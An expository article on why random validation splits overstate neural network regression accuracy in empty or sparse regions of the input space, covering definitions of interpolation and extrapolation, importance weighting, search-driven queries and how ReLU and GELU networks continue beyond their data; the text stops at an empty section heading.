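# Interpolation and extrapolation in neural network regression: why random validation splits can overstate accuracy in empty regions of the input space

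## Regression, held-out data and the meanings of extrapolation

Regression is the prediction of a number, such as the yield of a reactor, from other numbers, such as its pressure and temperature. A model that does this is called a regressor. Neural networks are now common regressors in engineering and the sciences, often as fast substitutes for slow simulations. Their builders usually judge them by their errors on data set aside at random before training. This is a good test of accuracy on new inputs that resemble the old ones, but it gives almost no information about accuracy on kinds of input that the data set lacks, even though the network still returns a number for them.

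Holt, Zanisi and colleagues (2026) give a typical example of regression in *Machine learning surrogates for multi-geometry EDGE2D-EIRENE studies of MAST Upgrade*. They trained neural networks to replace EDGE2D-EIRENE, a code that simulates the edge of the plasma in a British fusion experiment. Six inputs describe each run, including the plasma density, the input power and the rate of nitrogen injection. A separate network predicts each of the twelve targets, which are quantities the code computes, such as the peak electron temperature at the plate where the exhaust lands. New runs of the code took a median of 2.61 hours on four processor cores, while a trained network returns its estimate in under two milliseconds.

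### Training and scoring a network

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. This function is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves other inputs unchanged. Holt and colleagues used a network with three hidden layers of 256 ReLUs each and 135,937 weights in total.

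Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, which is the average squared difference between prediction and target over the training points. Gradient descent calculates how the loss changes with each weight, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, point out that the function with the lowest expected squared error returns, at every input, the mean of the targets that occur there. Training a network on squared loss is therefore an attempt to estimate that local mean.

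Three metrics commonly summarise the errors on N held-out points. Here yᵢ is a true value, ŷᵢ is its prediction, and ȳ is the mean of the true values.

- Root-mean-square error: RMSE = √[ (1/N) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² ]
- Mean absolute error: MAE = (1/N) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|
- Coefficient of determination: R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

RMSE and MAE are in the units of the target. R² has no units, which makes it popular for comparing targets of different kinds. *sklearn.metrics.r2_score*, a documentation page for the Python library scikit-learn, gives an example with true values 3, −0.5, 2 and 7 and predictions 2.5, 0, 2 and 8. The absolute errors are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 1, so the MAE is 0.5, the RMSE about 0.61 and R² about 0.95. The error of 1 makes up half of the total absolute error but two thirds of the total squared error, which is why RMSE is more sensitive than MAE to a few large errors.

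R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the mean, and it has no lower limit. Predicting 3, 2, 1 when the truth is 1, 2, 3 gives an R² of −3. R² can also be negative when the errors are small. One of Holt and colleagues' targets is the position of a radiating front in the plasma, on a scale from 0 to 1. Over the whole test set, the RMSE is 0.0303 and R² is 0.989. Among the runs where the front sits within 0.05 of the plate, the RMSE is slightly lower, at 0.0268, but R² is −8.02. The true positions in that subset hardly vary, so even small errors are large compared with that variation. R² values from two validation sets are therefore hard to compare without checking how much the target varies in each, or looking at RMSE as well.

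### The random split and what it assumes

These figures are not very informative when computed on the training points, because a network with enough weights can memorize those points. The builder therefore holds some data out. A random split assigns points to training or validation by chance, commonly four fifths to training and one fifth to validation, as Holt and colleagues did. Many projects hold out two portions, one for choosing settings and another, the test set, for the final figure. Duarte and colleagues warn against ever using the test set to make decisions about the model. When both portions come from the same random draw, they share the weakness discussed here, so "validation" will refer to either.

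The score from a single random split depends partly on which points are held out, and k-fold cross-validation reduces that dependence. scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* describes a procedure in which the builder divides the data into k folds of about equal size, trains on all but one, and scores the model on the remaining fold. The builder repeats this for every fold and averages the k scores. With 10,000 points and k = 5, each model trains on 8,000 points and each point is used for validation once. If the points are assigned to folds at random, this amounts to five random splits, so the validation points still come from the same distribution as the training points.

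Both procedures assume that the data points are independent draws from the same distribution, which statisticians abbreviate as i.i.d. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) applies this assumption to new data as well as the training sample. If it holds, the average squared error on held-out points is an unbiased estimate of the average squared error on new data.

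A random split makes training and validation points alike, because both come from the same draw. *Towards certification*, by Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues (2024), includes this similarity in its proposed definition of an "adequate" split for networks in the aircraft industry. But a random split cannot ensure that future inputs will follow the same distribution, which depends on how people use the model. According to scikit-learn's guide, the i.i.d. assumption "rarely holds in practice". The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) gives the example of car photographs, which can meet the assumption if they were taken over a short period but not if they span several decades, because car models change.

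A model's query distribution is the distribution of the inputs on which people will use it. When a model replaces a simulation, this distribution often differs from that of the data because the model is meant for trying things that nobody has simulated. *Learning-Augmented Optimization for Strategic Two-Echelon Spare Parts Network Design* (2026) describes a regressor that scores new supply-network configurations as a search program generates them, and acknowledges that its random split measures interpolation within the observed data. Roohi (2026), in *Machine learning for rarefied gas transport in vacuum and micro/nano systems*, similarly criticizes models that replace gas simulations, including those from Roohi's own group, because they are meant for exploring designs but are mostly tested with random splits over dense sweeps of closely similar cases. A structured split instead holds out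 whole groups, blocks, clusters or ranges, so that validation points lie away from training points.

### A two-input example

Suppose an engineer has 10,000 simulation runs with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each scaled from 0 to 1. Every possible pair of inputs is a point in a square. The two inputs differ by less than 0.2 in every run, so the runs lie in a band along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The band has a gap in the middle, with no runs where x₁ + x₂ is between 0.9 and 1.1. The runs are spread evenly over the rest of the band. The engineer picks 8,000 runs at random to train a network and keeps the other 2,000 to validate it.

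The two triangles outside the band have sides of 0.8 along the edges of the square, so their combined area is 0.8² = 0.64, which leaves 0.36 for the band. The gap in the band is a tilted rectangle of area 0.4 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.04. Data therefore cover 32% of the square, the gap covers 4%, and the two empty corners cover 64%.

Suppose the engineer wants predictions at two points. The first, (0.5, 0.5), is in the middle of the gap, about 0.07 from the nearest part of the square with runs. The second, (0.9, 0.1), is deep in an empty corner, about 0.43 from the nearest runs. Both lie well within each input's range. A histogram of x₁ alone has runs all the way from 0 to 1, with a dip to half the usual height in the middle. The histogram of x₂ looks the same, so an engineer who checks the inputs one at a time will find nothing missing.

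Holes like these are common, and correlated inputs produce them. Hooker and Mentch (2019) use nearly the same example in *Please Stop Permuting Features*. Two inputs rise and fall together, so the data lie along the diagonal of a square, and no data point pairs a large value of one input with a small value of the other. Sometimes the missing combination cannot occur. In a model with inputs for sex and pregnancy, another of their examples, an empty corner would represent pregnant men. That corner does no harm if nobody asks for a prediction there. For validation, an empty region is therefore a part of the input space where the data set has no points but queries may fall.

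In other places, data are scarce because the simulations take too long to run. Holt and colleagues launched 38,412 simulations and kept the 23,379 that converged. Runs failed more often at higher rates of nitrogen injection, and the great majority of the failed nitrogen runs had used up their 48 hours of computing time. The data are therefore fewest where the code is slowest, which is also where a fast substitute would save the most time. If too many runs fail, they leave a sparse region, which has some points but too few to determine the function or measure the error. Other conditions go unsampled for safety reasons, since plant operators will not risk bursting a vessel to collect training data.

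Sampling habits also leave gaps. Chemists tend to measure families of related compounds, so the data form clusters with little between them. With many inputs, even careful sampling leaves gaps. Lacasa and colleagues note that the number of points needed to cover the input space grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Their problem, the strength of aircraft fuselage panels, has 26 inputs. Dividing each into ten intervals would give 10²⁶ cells to fill.

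### What "interpolation" means

Whether the engineer's two queries call for interpolation or extrapolation depends on the definition. In an appendix on numerical methods, the astronomy paper *Physics of Eclipsing Binaries. VI. Hot, compact stars* (2026) describes interpolation as estimation within the range of the existing data points and extrapolation as estimation beyond it. If this definition is applied to one input at a time, both queries are interpolation. Environmental modellers also consider combinations of inputs. R-universe's software manual *Package 'dsmextraLite'* distinguishes univariate extrapolation, where a single input is outside its range, from combinatorial extrapolation, where every input is within its range but the combination is new. Under this definition, (0.9, 0.1) is a combinatorial extrapolation.

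A stricter definition uses the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the training points. In two dimensions, it is the area enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines a prediction as interpolation if the new point falls inside the hull or on its boundary, and as extrapolation otherwise. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had adopted the same definition after a search of the machine-learning literature found no existing one.

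In the example, the hull is the whole diagonal band, including the gap, because there are runs at both ends of the band and the hull covers everything between them. So (0.9, 0.1) is now extrapolation and (0.5, 0.5) is still interpolation, although there are no runs around it. *Everything all at once* (2025), which uses the hull for mixtures of pesticides and other exposures, acknowledges that regions inside it may have little or no support in the data, but calls interpolation there "typically more palatable than extrapolation". Lacasa and colleagues are more cautious. They describe "data holes" inside the hull and do not consider being inside it sufficient for a good prediction. The hull has the opposite problem when there are many inputs, because almost every new point then lies outside it and counts as extrapolation.

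Someone deciding whether to trust a prediction needs to know whether there are training points close by and on all sides. *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?* (2025) approximates this check by sorting test points with a kernel density estimate, a smoothed measure of how densely the training points lie around a location. Both of the engineer's queries are extrapolation by this standard. However, the answer can depend on the space in which the points are compared. Researchers who predict the properties of materials often test extrapolation by holding out a whole chemical or structural group. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) found that many such groups lie within the domain of the training data when the materials are compared by the features that represent them, so those tests mostly measured interpolation.

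Learning theorists use "interpolation" in yet another sense, to mean that a model fits its training data exactly. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss "benign" interpolation, the puzzle of why networks that fit perfectly can still predict new data well. This meaning is independent of where a query lies. A network that fits all 8,000 training runs exactly has no more data in the empty corner than one that misses each of them slightly. Balestriero and colleagues warn against confusing the two meanings.

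From here on, interpolation means prediction at a point well surrounded by training data. Extrapolation means prediction in an empty region, whether beyond the edge of the data or in a gap inside it. The difference is one of degree. Predicting at either (0.5, 0.5) or (0.9, 0.1) is therefore extrapolation, though the first point is much closer to the data. Results based instead on the convex hull or on the range of each input will be labeled as such.

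## Why a random split cannot see an empty region

All 10,000 of the engineer's runs lie in the diagonal band, so the 2,000 validation runs do too. Their errors therefore cannot reflect how badly the network predicts in the gap or in the two empty corners. A little algebra shows how much the validation error can underestimate the error in use, and why some natural remedies fail.

### The error as a sum over regions

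Cut the input space into regions that do not overlap and together cover all of it. Region k contains a share pₖ of the data and receives a share qₖ of the queries, and the network's mean squared error there is eₖ. The mean over all points equals the regional means weighted by their shares, so:

- Expected validation error: MSE(validation) = Σ pₖ eₖ
- Expected error in use: MSE(use) = Σ qₖ eₖ

If queries are distributed within each region in the same way as the data, which is a safe simplification when the regions are small, the two sums have the same regional errors eₖ and differ only in the shares. A region without data has pₖ = 0, so its term in the validation sum is zero however large the network's error is there.

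Suppose that the engineer's queries spread evenly over the square and that the regional errors are as follows.

| Region | Share of data | Share of queries | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band | 1 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.04 | 9 |
| Corners | 0 | 0.64 | 100 |

The validation mean squared error is 1 × 1 = 1, so the validation RMSE is 1. In use, the mean squared error is 0.32 × 1 + 0.04 × 9 + 0.64 × 100 = 64.68, so the RMSE is about 8.0. The corners account for 99% of that squared error. If the mean squared error in the corners were 10,000, the RMSE in use would be about 80, and the validation RMSE would still be 1.

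More data from the same band does not help. A million runs would give a very precise estimate of Σ pₖ eₖ, which is the wrong sum. K-fold cross-validation does not help either, because its folds all have the same expected shares pₖ.

A random split can also lead builders to select the worse model. Suppose a second network has a mean squared error of 1.05 in the band, 9 in the gap and 4 in the corners. Its RMSE in use would be about 1.8, against 8.0 for the first network, but the first network would still have the better validation score, 1 against 1.05. Builders use the same score to choose the number of layers and to decide when to stop training, so they make those choices without measuring error in the corners.

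Breaking the score down by region can reveal uneven accuracy that a single figure hides, but binning by one parameter at a time would not find the engineer's corners. *A differentiable machine learning small-angle X-ray scattering analysis framework* (2026) describes such a check on a network whose predictions guide a search over the whole parameter domain, so good average accuracy was not enough. The network's builders sorted 1,024 held-out samples into quantile bins by each parameter in turn and compared the median errors, which were roughly level for most parameters. Quantile bins contain equal numbers of points, so none is ever empty. Each bin also covers only one parameter, and every bin of x₁ would contain runs from the band.

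### Sparse regions and the rule of three

Sparse regions enter the validation sum, but with very little weight. Suppose each run has a 0.1% chance of landing in a given region, so the full set has about ten runs there. A validation set of 2,000 runs has two there on average, and the probability that it has none is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%.

Suppose also that the network is off by 10 in this region and by 1 everywhere else. The expected mean squared error on the validation set is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099, which gives an RMSE of about 1.05. A builder who sees only this figure, and not the RMSE of 1.00 outside the region, would hardly be alarmed. Yet if 20% of the queries in use fall in the region, the RMSE is √(0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 100), or about 4.6.

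Two errors of 10 among 1,998 errors of 1 do stand out in a plot of the individual errors, which is a good reason to draw one. Lacasa and colleagues report an R² of 0.999 for one failure mode on roughly a million test points, but they still recommend looking at the whole distribution of errors, because an average can hide input combinations where a network does badly.

A plot can suggest a problem in a region, but two points are too few to estimate the error there reliably. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, a 95% confidence interval for the region's true RMSE runs from about half the measured value to about six times it.

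If none of n independent validation points has an error above some limit, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 3/n of all points from the same distribution would have errors above it. This bound, called the rule of three, comes from solving (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate r, which gives r ≈ 3/n because −ln 0.05 is very nearly 3. For 2,000 points without a failure, the bound is 0.15%.

That bound applies to points from the same distribution as the validation set. Suppose every error in the band is below 2 and every error outside it is above 2. The engineer would see no failures in 2,000 runs and could correctly conclude that the failure rate is below 0.15% for new runs from the band. But the failure rate would be 68% for queries spread evenly over the square.

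### Reweighting the validation errors

If the validation sum uses the shares pₖ where it should use qₖ, the obvious repair is to multiply every validation error in region k by qₖ/pₖ. The regions are not even necessary. Let p(x) be the density of the data at the input x and q(x) the density of the queries. Weighting each squared error by w(x) = q(x)/p(x) gives an expected value of

∫ [q(x)/p(x)] · error(x) · p(x) dx = ∫ q(x) · error(x) dx,

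which is the mean squared error in use. Statisticians call this importance weighting. It assumes covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of the inputs changes but the relation between input and output does not. For a network that replaces a simulation this is usually true, since the same code would answer the queries.

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) applied the idea to cross-validation in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*. They proved that the weighted score is almost unbiased for any model and any loss function if the ratio q(x)/p(x) is finite and known at the training points. A small bias remains because each fold's model trains on slightly fewer points than the final one.

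In their regression example, Sugiyama and colleagues fitted a straight line to a smooth, wave-like function. The 150 training inputs followed a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, while the test inputs had mean 2 and standard deviation 0.25, so only about three or four training points would lie beyond the centre of the test distribution. They used cross-validation to choose the setting that controlled how strongly the fit favoured training points near the test inputs. Over 1,000 repetitions, the mean test error was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 with the weighted version. Choosing the setting by the true test error would have given 0.069.

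So the method can work very well, but it becomes erratic when a few points have to stand for many queries. Take the sparse region again, with 0.1% of the data and 20% of the queries. Each validation run there receives a weight of 200, and every other run a weight of about 0.8. The true RMSE in use is 4.6. The result depends on how many validation runs happen to land in the region:

| Validation runs in the region | Probability | Ordinary RMSE | Weighted RMSE |
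|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 27.1% | 1.02 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 27.1% | 1.05 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 18.0% | 1.07 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 9.0% | 1.09 | 6.4 |

The weighted mean squared error is correct on average over many splits, but the engineer has only one split. In the worst row, weighting makes the score look better than it did unweighted. A common measure of the precision lost to weighting is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². With two runs in the region it is about 49, so the 2,000 weighted runs give about as much precision as 49 runs drawn from the query distribution. Five-fold cross-validation would narrow the spread by using all ten or so runs in the region, but that is still a small sample.

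*Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that a few training points, or even one, can dominate a weighted fit. It also notes that error guarantees for these methods require the average squared weight to be finite, a condition that often fails in practice. *Stratified Learning* (2021) notes that the variance of the weighted estimate can rise sharply with the number of inputs. One compromise is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which reduces the variance but leaves part of the shift uncorrected. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that the best power depends on things the builder does not know, including the noise and the severity of the shift.

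The builder must also know the weights, which requires describing the queries in advance and estimating two densities or their ratio. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the existing theory assumes the ratio either has an upper limit or is known exactly.

In an empty region the ratio has no finite value, and there is no validation error to multiply by it. If the engineer weights the available runs anyway, each gets a weight of 0.32, the ratio of query density to data density in the band. The weighted RMSE is then √0.32, or about 0.57, when the true RMSE is 8.0. One warning sign is that the weights average 0.32, the share of queries that fall where there are data, whereas correct weights should average 1. Rescaling the weights to average 1, as is common, removes this warning and restores the original RMSE of 1.

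Sugiyama and colleagues describe their setting in a footnote as "weak" extrapolation, where training samples are few, and distinguish it from prediction in regions with no training samples.

### Why no other test on the same data would help

In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) prove that, in an important case, no statistic of the 10,000 runs can reveal what happens in the corners. They consider two candidate functions, P₁ and P₂, that nearly agree on the part of the input space where the training data lie, which they call the window. The root-mean-square difference between the functions over the training distribution is at most ε.

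One of the two functions then generates n data points, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to the outputs. Somebody must decide from these points which function it was. Any rule is allowed, including a comparison of training errors, of errors on held-out points from the window, or of cross-validation scores. Proposition 1 of the paper states that, for whichever function the rule identifies less reliably, its probability of being right is at most

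Φ(√n · ε / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

To prove the bound, we first fix the inputs. The data are then n numbers scattered around one of two known lists of values. The best possible rule chooses the closer list and is right with probability Φ(S/2σ), where S² = Σ [P₁(xᵢ) − P₂(xᵢ)]² is the squared distance between the lists. On average over the random inputs, S² is at most nε². Because Φ(√v/2σ) is a concave function of v, the average probability of being right is at most Φ(ε√n/2σ), which is the bound.

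In Aguilar and colleagues' example, n = 200, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.071 give a bound of 0.842, so even the ideal rule can be wrong about one time in six. Shrinking ε to 0.007 lowers the bound to about 0.54. If the two functions agree exactly on the window, the bound is 0.5, so no rule can do better than a coin toss with any amount of data.

In the engineer's example, a second function could agree exactly with the true one throughout the band but bend away from it by 10 in the corners. Any score computed on the 10,000 runs would be the same for both functions. This includes cross-validation scores, because cross-validation only splits the same runs in different ways.

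When the functions differ inside the window, the bound is informative only if √n · ε is small compared with σ. Otherwise it approaches 1 and excludes nothing. Many simulation codes have almost no noise, so even a slight difference there could show up in the data. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that several of their own experiments, which the next section covers, lie outside the informative range. For noiseless data, the result is simply that two functions are indistinguishable if they agree at every observed input.

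Smoothness limits how much a function can change over short distances, but it helps less in the corners. If the engineer knows that the function never changes by more than 10 per unit of distance, it can change by at most about 0.7 between the nearest runs and the middle of the gap, but by up to 4.3 on the way to (0.9, 0.1). That slope limit has to come from other knowledge, because runs from the band cannot confirm that it holds in the corners. Proposition 1 does not require strange functions. Aguilar and colleagues stress that two smooth, plausible candidates are enough, and that only data from beyond the window can distinguish between them. Without such data, which continuation the model follows depends on the builder's assumptions.

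### When the random split is right

If qₖ = pₖ in every region, the two sums are identical, and the random split measures what the builder needs. An engineer whose queries will all fall in the band, distributed like the runs, can rely on the RMSE of 1. Sparse regions don't change this, because queries will be as rare there as data. The exception is a use where a single large error can do serious harm. At 100,000 queries a year, a region that receives 0.1% of them still produces about 100 bad predictions.

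Some critics of random splits overstate the problem. Ecologists have debated this for years because they often train models on scattered field measurements and then predict for a whole map. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) reviewed the debate in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* and extended an earlier simulation of forest biomass in the Amazon basin. Their model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, but the argument about shares applies to any regressor. Random cross-validation was suitable when the training points were spread at random over the area of the map, but it underestimated the error when they were clustered. Holding out whole spatial blocks overstated the error for randomly spread points because it tested the model farther from its data than the map required.

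Most real cases fall between these extremes, as Linnenbrink and colleagues say. A random split should therefore be judged by how far the query distribution is from the data distribution. The size of the resulting error has to be measured, and a later section covers this.

### Queries chosen by a search

So far the query shares qₖ have been fixed in advance. But many networks that replace simulations are used in a search for the input with the best predicted value. The queries that matter most are then the ones the search returns, and these depend on the network's errors.

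*Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure. The builder trains a network f̂ on a fixed data set by minimizing the squared error, then starts from some design x and repeatedly moves it a small step in the direction that raises the prediction fastest, x ← x + η ∇f̂(x), where η sets the step size. The prediction at any point is the true value plus an error, so the search moves towards points where the true value is high or the error is large and positive. Training does not limit that error where there are no data.

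Selecting the candidate with the highest prediction can fail even when the search stays within the data. Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that a model can have an R² arbitrarily close to 1 and still rank the worst candidate first. For example, suppose 10,000 candidates have true values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the model is exact for all but the worst one, for which it predicts 1.01. R² is about 0.999, but the search returns the worst candidate because its prediction is the highest.

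Ma and Zhao also bound how fast the effect grows with the number N of candidates. If the errors average zero and have a typical size σ (formally, they are σ-sub-Gaussian), the expected overprediction at the chosen candidate is at most 2σ√(ln N). They prove that it is at least 0.63σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) in some cases with independent Gaussian errors. With 1,000 candidates these bounds are about 5.3σ and 2.0σ, and with a million candidates about 7.4σ and 3.0σ. A network that is unbiased on a random validation set will thus still overpredict, on average, at the candidate its user chooses.

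Rare errors become common among the selected candidates in the same way. Suppose a random check correctly finds that the model badly overpredicts 0.1% of candidates. A pool of 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of containing at least one of them. If their predictions are higher than all the others, the search picks one of them in 63% of pools.

These results hold even when errors are equally large everywhere. When errors are larger away from the data, the search is more likely to end there. In the engineer's square, errors are typically ten times as large in the corners as in the band. A network's errors vary smoothly, so its predictions may be too high or too low across a whole corner. If each outcome is equally likely and the two corners are independent, predictions are too high in at least one corner in three cases out of four. A search for the maximum will then end in such a corner, unless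 the true function has a strong peak in the band.

Theoretical results support the worry that accuracy on average is not enough. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews results by Eric Balkanski and Yaron Singer on convex functions, which have a single valley and are normally easy to minimize. Balkanski and Singer constructed a class of such functions, with values between 0 and 1, that a model can learn well on average from a moderate number of random samples. But no algorithm that has only such samples can guarantee a result much closer than 1/2 to the minimum, because the part of the function that determines the minimum almost never shows up in the samples. Qian and colleagues also prove that, for several kinds of problem, the model only needs to be accurate along the path that the search takes, but a random split does not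 measure accuracy on that path.

Engineers have run into this problem when designing inductors for microchips. *HFORD* (2026) calls it the "optimization illusion". A network with good accuracy on held-out data predicts that a design meets its target almost perfectly, but the electromagnetic solver's result does not match the prediction.

In *WingBench*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested search methods for aircraft wings with 38 input variables. Most of the methods could use AeroTransformer, a network trained only on wings for which the flow simulation had converged. Of 6,629 requests for a full simulation, 4,009 returned no score, usually because the software could not build a valid mesh around the wing or the flow calculation failed. The network often predicted strong performance in regions where the simulation was unreliable. These failures show that searches left the region covered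 by the network's training data. They are specific to one software setup and do not show that the wings were physically impossible.

In the same study, Yang and colleagues trained standard classifiers, rather than regressors, on the original records to predict which wings would fail. The classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.71 in cross-validation, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but 0.41 to 0.75 on the wings that the search methods proposed. Cross-validation was therefore a poor guide to whether a classifier would be useful.

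*Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (Yeh, 2026) reports the size of prediction errors in power electronics design. The model was a support vector machine, not a neural network, and was trained on only 48 designs. Depending on the search algorithm, 69% or 82% of the best designs found had at least one layer thickness within 1% of its permitted limit, where the data were sparsest. Yeh then simulated some of these designs. For those with the lowest predicted stress in the ceramic layer, the model had underpredicted that stress by 26%, although its predictions of warping were within about 1% for all the designs checked. Adding the new simulations to the training data reduced the stress error to about 10%.

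Two details weaken this as evidence against random validation. The stress value changed by up to 16% depending on how fine the simulation mesh was. The problem had also been partly visible in held-out data, since the stress model's R² was 0.81 in cross-validation but only about 0.32 on the twelve test designs. The three largest test errors came from a corner of the design space with a single training design.

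A search can avoid this outcome. Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari (2025), in *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design*, trained five networks on part of a database of 150,000 simulations. During the search, they rejected any design too far from its 20 nearest training points. The networks' normalized RMSE was 0.0223 on test data from the training distribution and 0.0595 on a test set shifted away from it. They then simulated 20 of the wings that the search had found, at three speeds each. The error on these 60 cases was 0.0228, almost the same as on the unshifted test data. The distance limit probably explains much of this result, although the search also rejected designs whose predicted lift was too uncertain.

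Simulating the chosen designs, as Yeh and Lipaei et al. did, is also the efficient way to check a model intended for search. Ma and Zhao compare two kinds of check for a model that picks the best of N candidates. Checking random candidates takes on the order of N/ρ true evaluations to guarantee that at most a fraction ρ of the model's picks fail. Drawing a fresh pool of candidates many times and evaluating only the model's pick from each takes on the order of 1/ρ. For N = 1,000 and ρ = 5%, the first check takes tens of thousands of simulations and the second a few dozen. The rule of three is valid here because the checked picks come from the same process as the picks made in use, so 60 picks without a failure put the failure rate below about 5%. The result holds until someone retrains the model or changes the pool of candidates.

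## What networks predict where they have no data

A network returns a number for every input, so it has to continue its function through empty regions in some way. Suppose an engineer trains a network on y = x² with many points between x = 0 and x = 1, and then asks for a prediction at x = 3, where the true value is 9. Networks commonly continue in one of three ways:

| Continuation beyond x = 1 | Prediction at x = 3 | Error |
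|---|---|---|
| Straight line with the slope at the edge | about 5 | −4 |
| Plateau at the edge value | about 1 | −8 |
| Return to the mean of the training targets | about 0.33 | −8.67 |

If the three networks fit the training range equally well, a random split gives them the same score. Their predictions outside that range depend mostly on the kind of input and on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its weighted sum.

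*A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (Kumar, 2025) shows two of these patterns in networks trained on the same data. Kumar trained three networks to predict how far a building sinks as the soil under it consolidates, using 20 observations from the first two years. The true settlement after t years is 100(1 − e^(−t/2)) mm. The networks each had two hidden layers of 32 units and differed only in their activation function. All three fitted the observations with an RMSE of 2 to 3 mm. At year ten, when the true settlement is 99.3 mm, the ReLU network predicted about 290 mm. The tanh and sigmoid networks, whose units level off for large inputs, predicted about 60 mm.

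The ReLU prediction is higher than a straight-line continuation of the true curve. The true curve rises by 18 mm a year at the edge of the data, and a line with that slope would reach about 210 mm. The network's line must have risen by about 28 mm a year, which is the true curve's slope some ten months before the edge. The network's slope was therefore about one and a half times the correct one, even though its error inside the data was only 2 or 3 mm.

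### Straight lines from ReLU networks

A ReLU unit outputs max(0, w·x + b), where x is the input, w the unit's weights and b a constant called the bias. Its output has a kink where w·x + b = 0 and is straight on either side. A network of finitely many such units is therefore piecewise linear with finitely many pieces. Along any ray, the network's output becomes a straight line after the last kink.

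That argument puts no limit on how far out the last kink is. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved that the function straightens quickly. Its Theorem 1 covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on squared loss in the "neural tangent kernel regime". In this idealization, the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and takes infinitely small training steps. The trained network is then equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of similarities between the query and the training points. The architecture determines the similarity function, so the behaviour far from the data can be calculated.

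Take a direction v from the origin and a query at distance t along it. Xu and colleagues proved that, as t grows,

f(tv + hv) − f(tv) → βᵥ · h for every h > 0,

where βᵥ is a constant slope that depends on the direction and the training data. To bring the slope within ε of βᵥ, t needs to be of order 1/ε, so the deviation from a straight line shrinks like 1/t.

A rough count of kinks makes this rate plausible. Along the ray, a unit has its kink at t = −b/(w·v). If the weights and biases are independent and standard normal, about 1/(πt) of the units have a kink farther out than t. That is about 3% of units beyond t = 10 and 0.3% beyond t = 100, so few units bend the function that far out.

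Xu and colleagues then tested real networks with two or four layers and 64 to 512 units in each, using over 2,000 combinations of data and training settings. For each combination, they drew 5,000 random directions and fitted a straight line to 100 predictions along each direction, starting at the edge of the data and moving outwards. They report in the main text that R² was always above 0.99, but in the appendix they give the more careful figure of over 96% of results. A straight line fitted to x² between x = 1 and x = 11 has an R² of about 0.96, so a network that continued the parabola would have fallen below 0.99.

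As the theorem implies, these networks extrapolated poorly when the target was a quadratic, a cosine or a square root. They could extrapolate the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which is linear along every ray from the origin, though only with suitable training settings.

If the true function is linear, a straight continuation can be exactly right, but the network must learn the right slope in every direction. By Theorem 2, in the same idealized regime, the network converges to the linear target everywhere as the number of training points grows, provided the training distribution includes a connected region that extends in every direction around the origin. In experiments with up to 32 inputs, errors beyond the training range were small when the data met this condition. They were much larger when one input was constant, or when some inputs were always positive or always negative.

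Whether the condition holds depends on where the origin is. An engineer who scales every input to between 0 and 1 has no data with negative inputs, so the condition fails. In the two-input example, moving the origin to (0.3, 0.3), inside one half of the band, and measuring the target relative to its value there would satisfy the condition. Moving the origin to the centre of the square would not, because the gap is there and no run lies in the direction of (0.9, 0.1). Choosing the origin this way is of limited practical use, though, because someone who knew the target was linear would not need a network.

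Smoother relatives of ReLU behave in much the same way. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) explain that a ReLU network continues in a straight line because its outermost linear pieces have no outer edge. They also tested GELU, a smooth activation function common in language models. A network of 64 GELU units, trained on x² between −3 and 3, rose on both sides, returning about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, where the true value is 40,000. A single GELU unit rises on one side and is flat on the other, so the network needed some units that rise to the left and others that rise to the right to fit a symmetric curve. Each group dominated on its own side. Of 15 networks of various widths, 14 grew without limit in both directions.

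### Plateaus from saturating units and layer normalization

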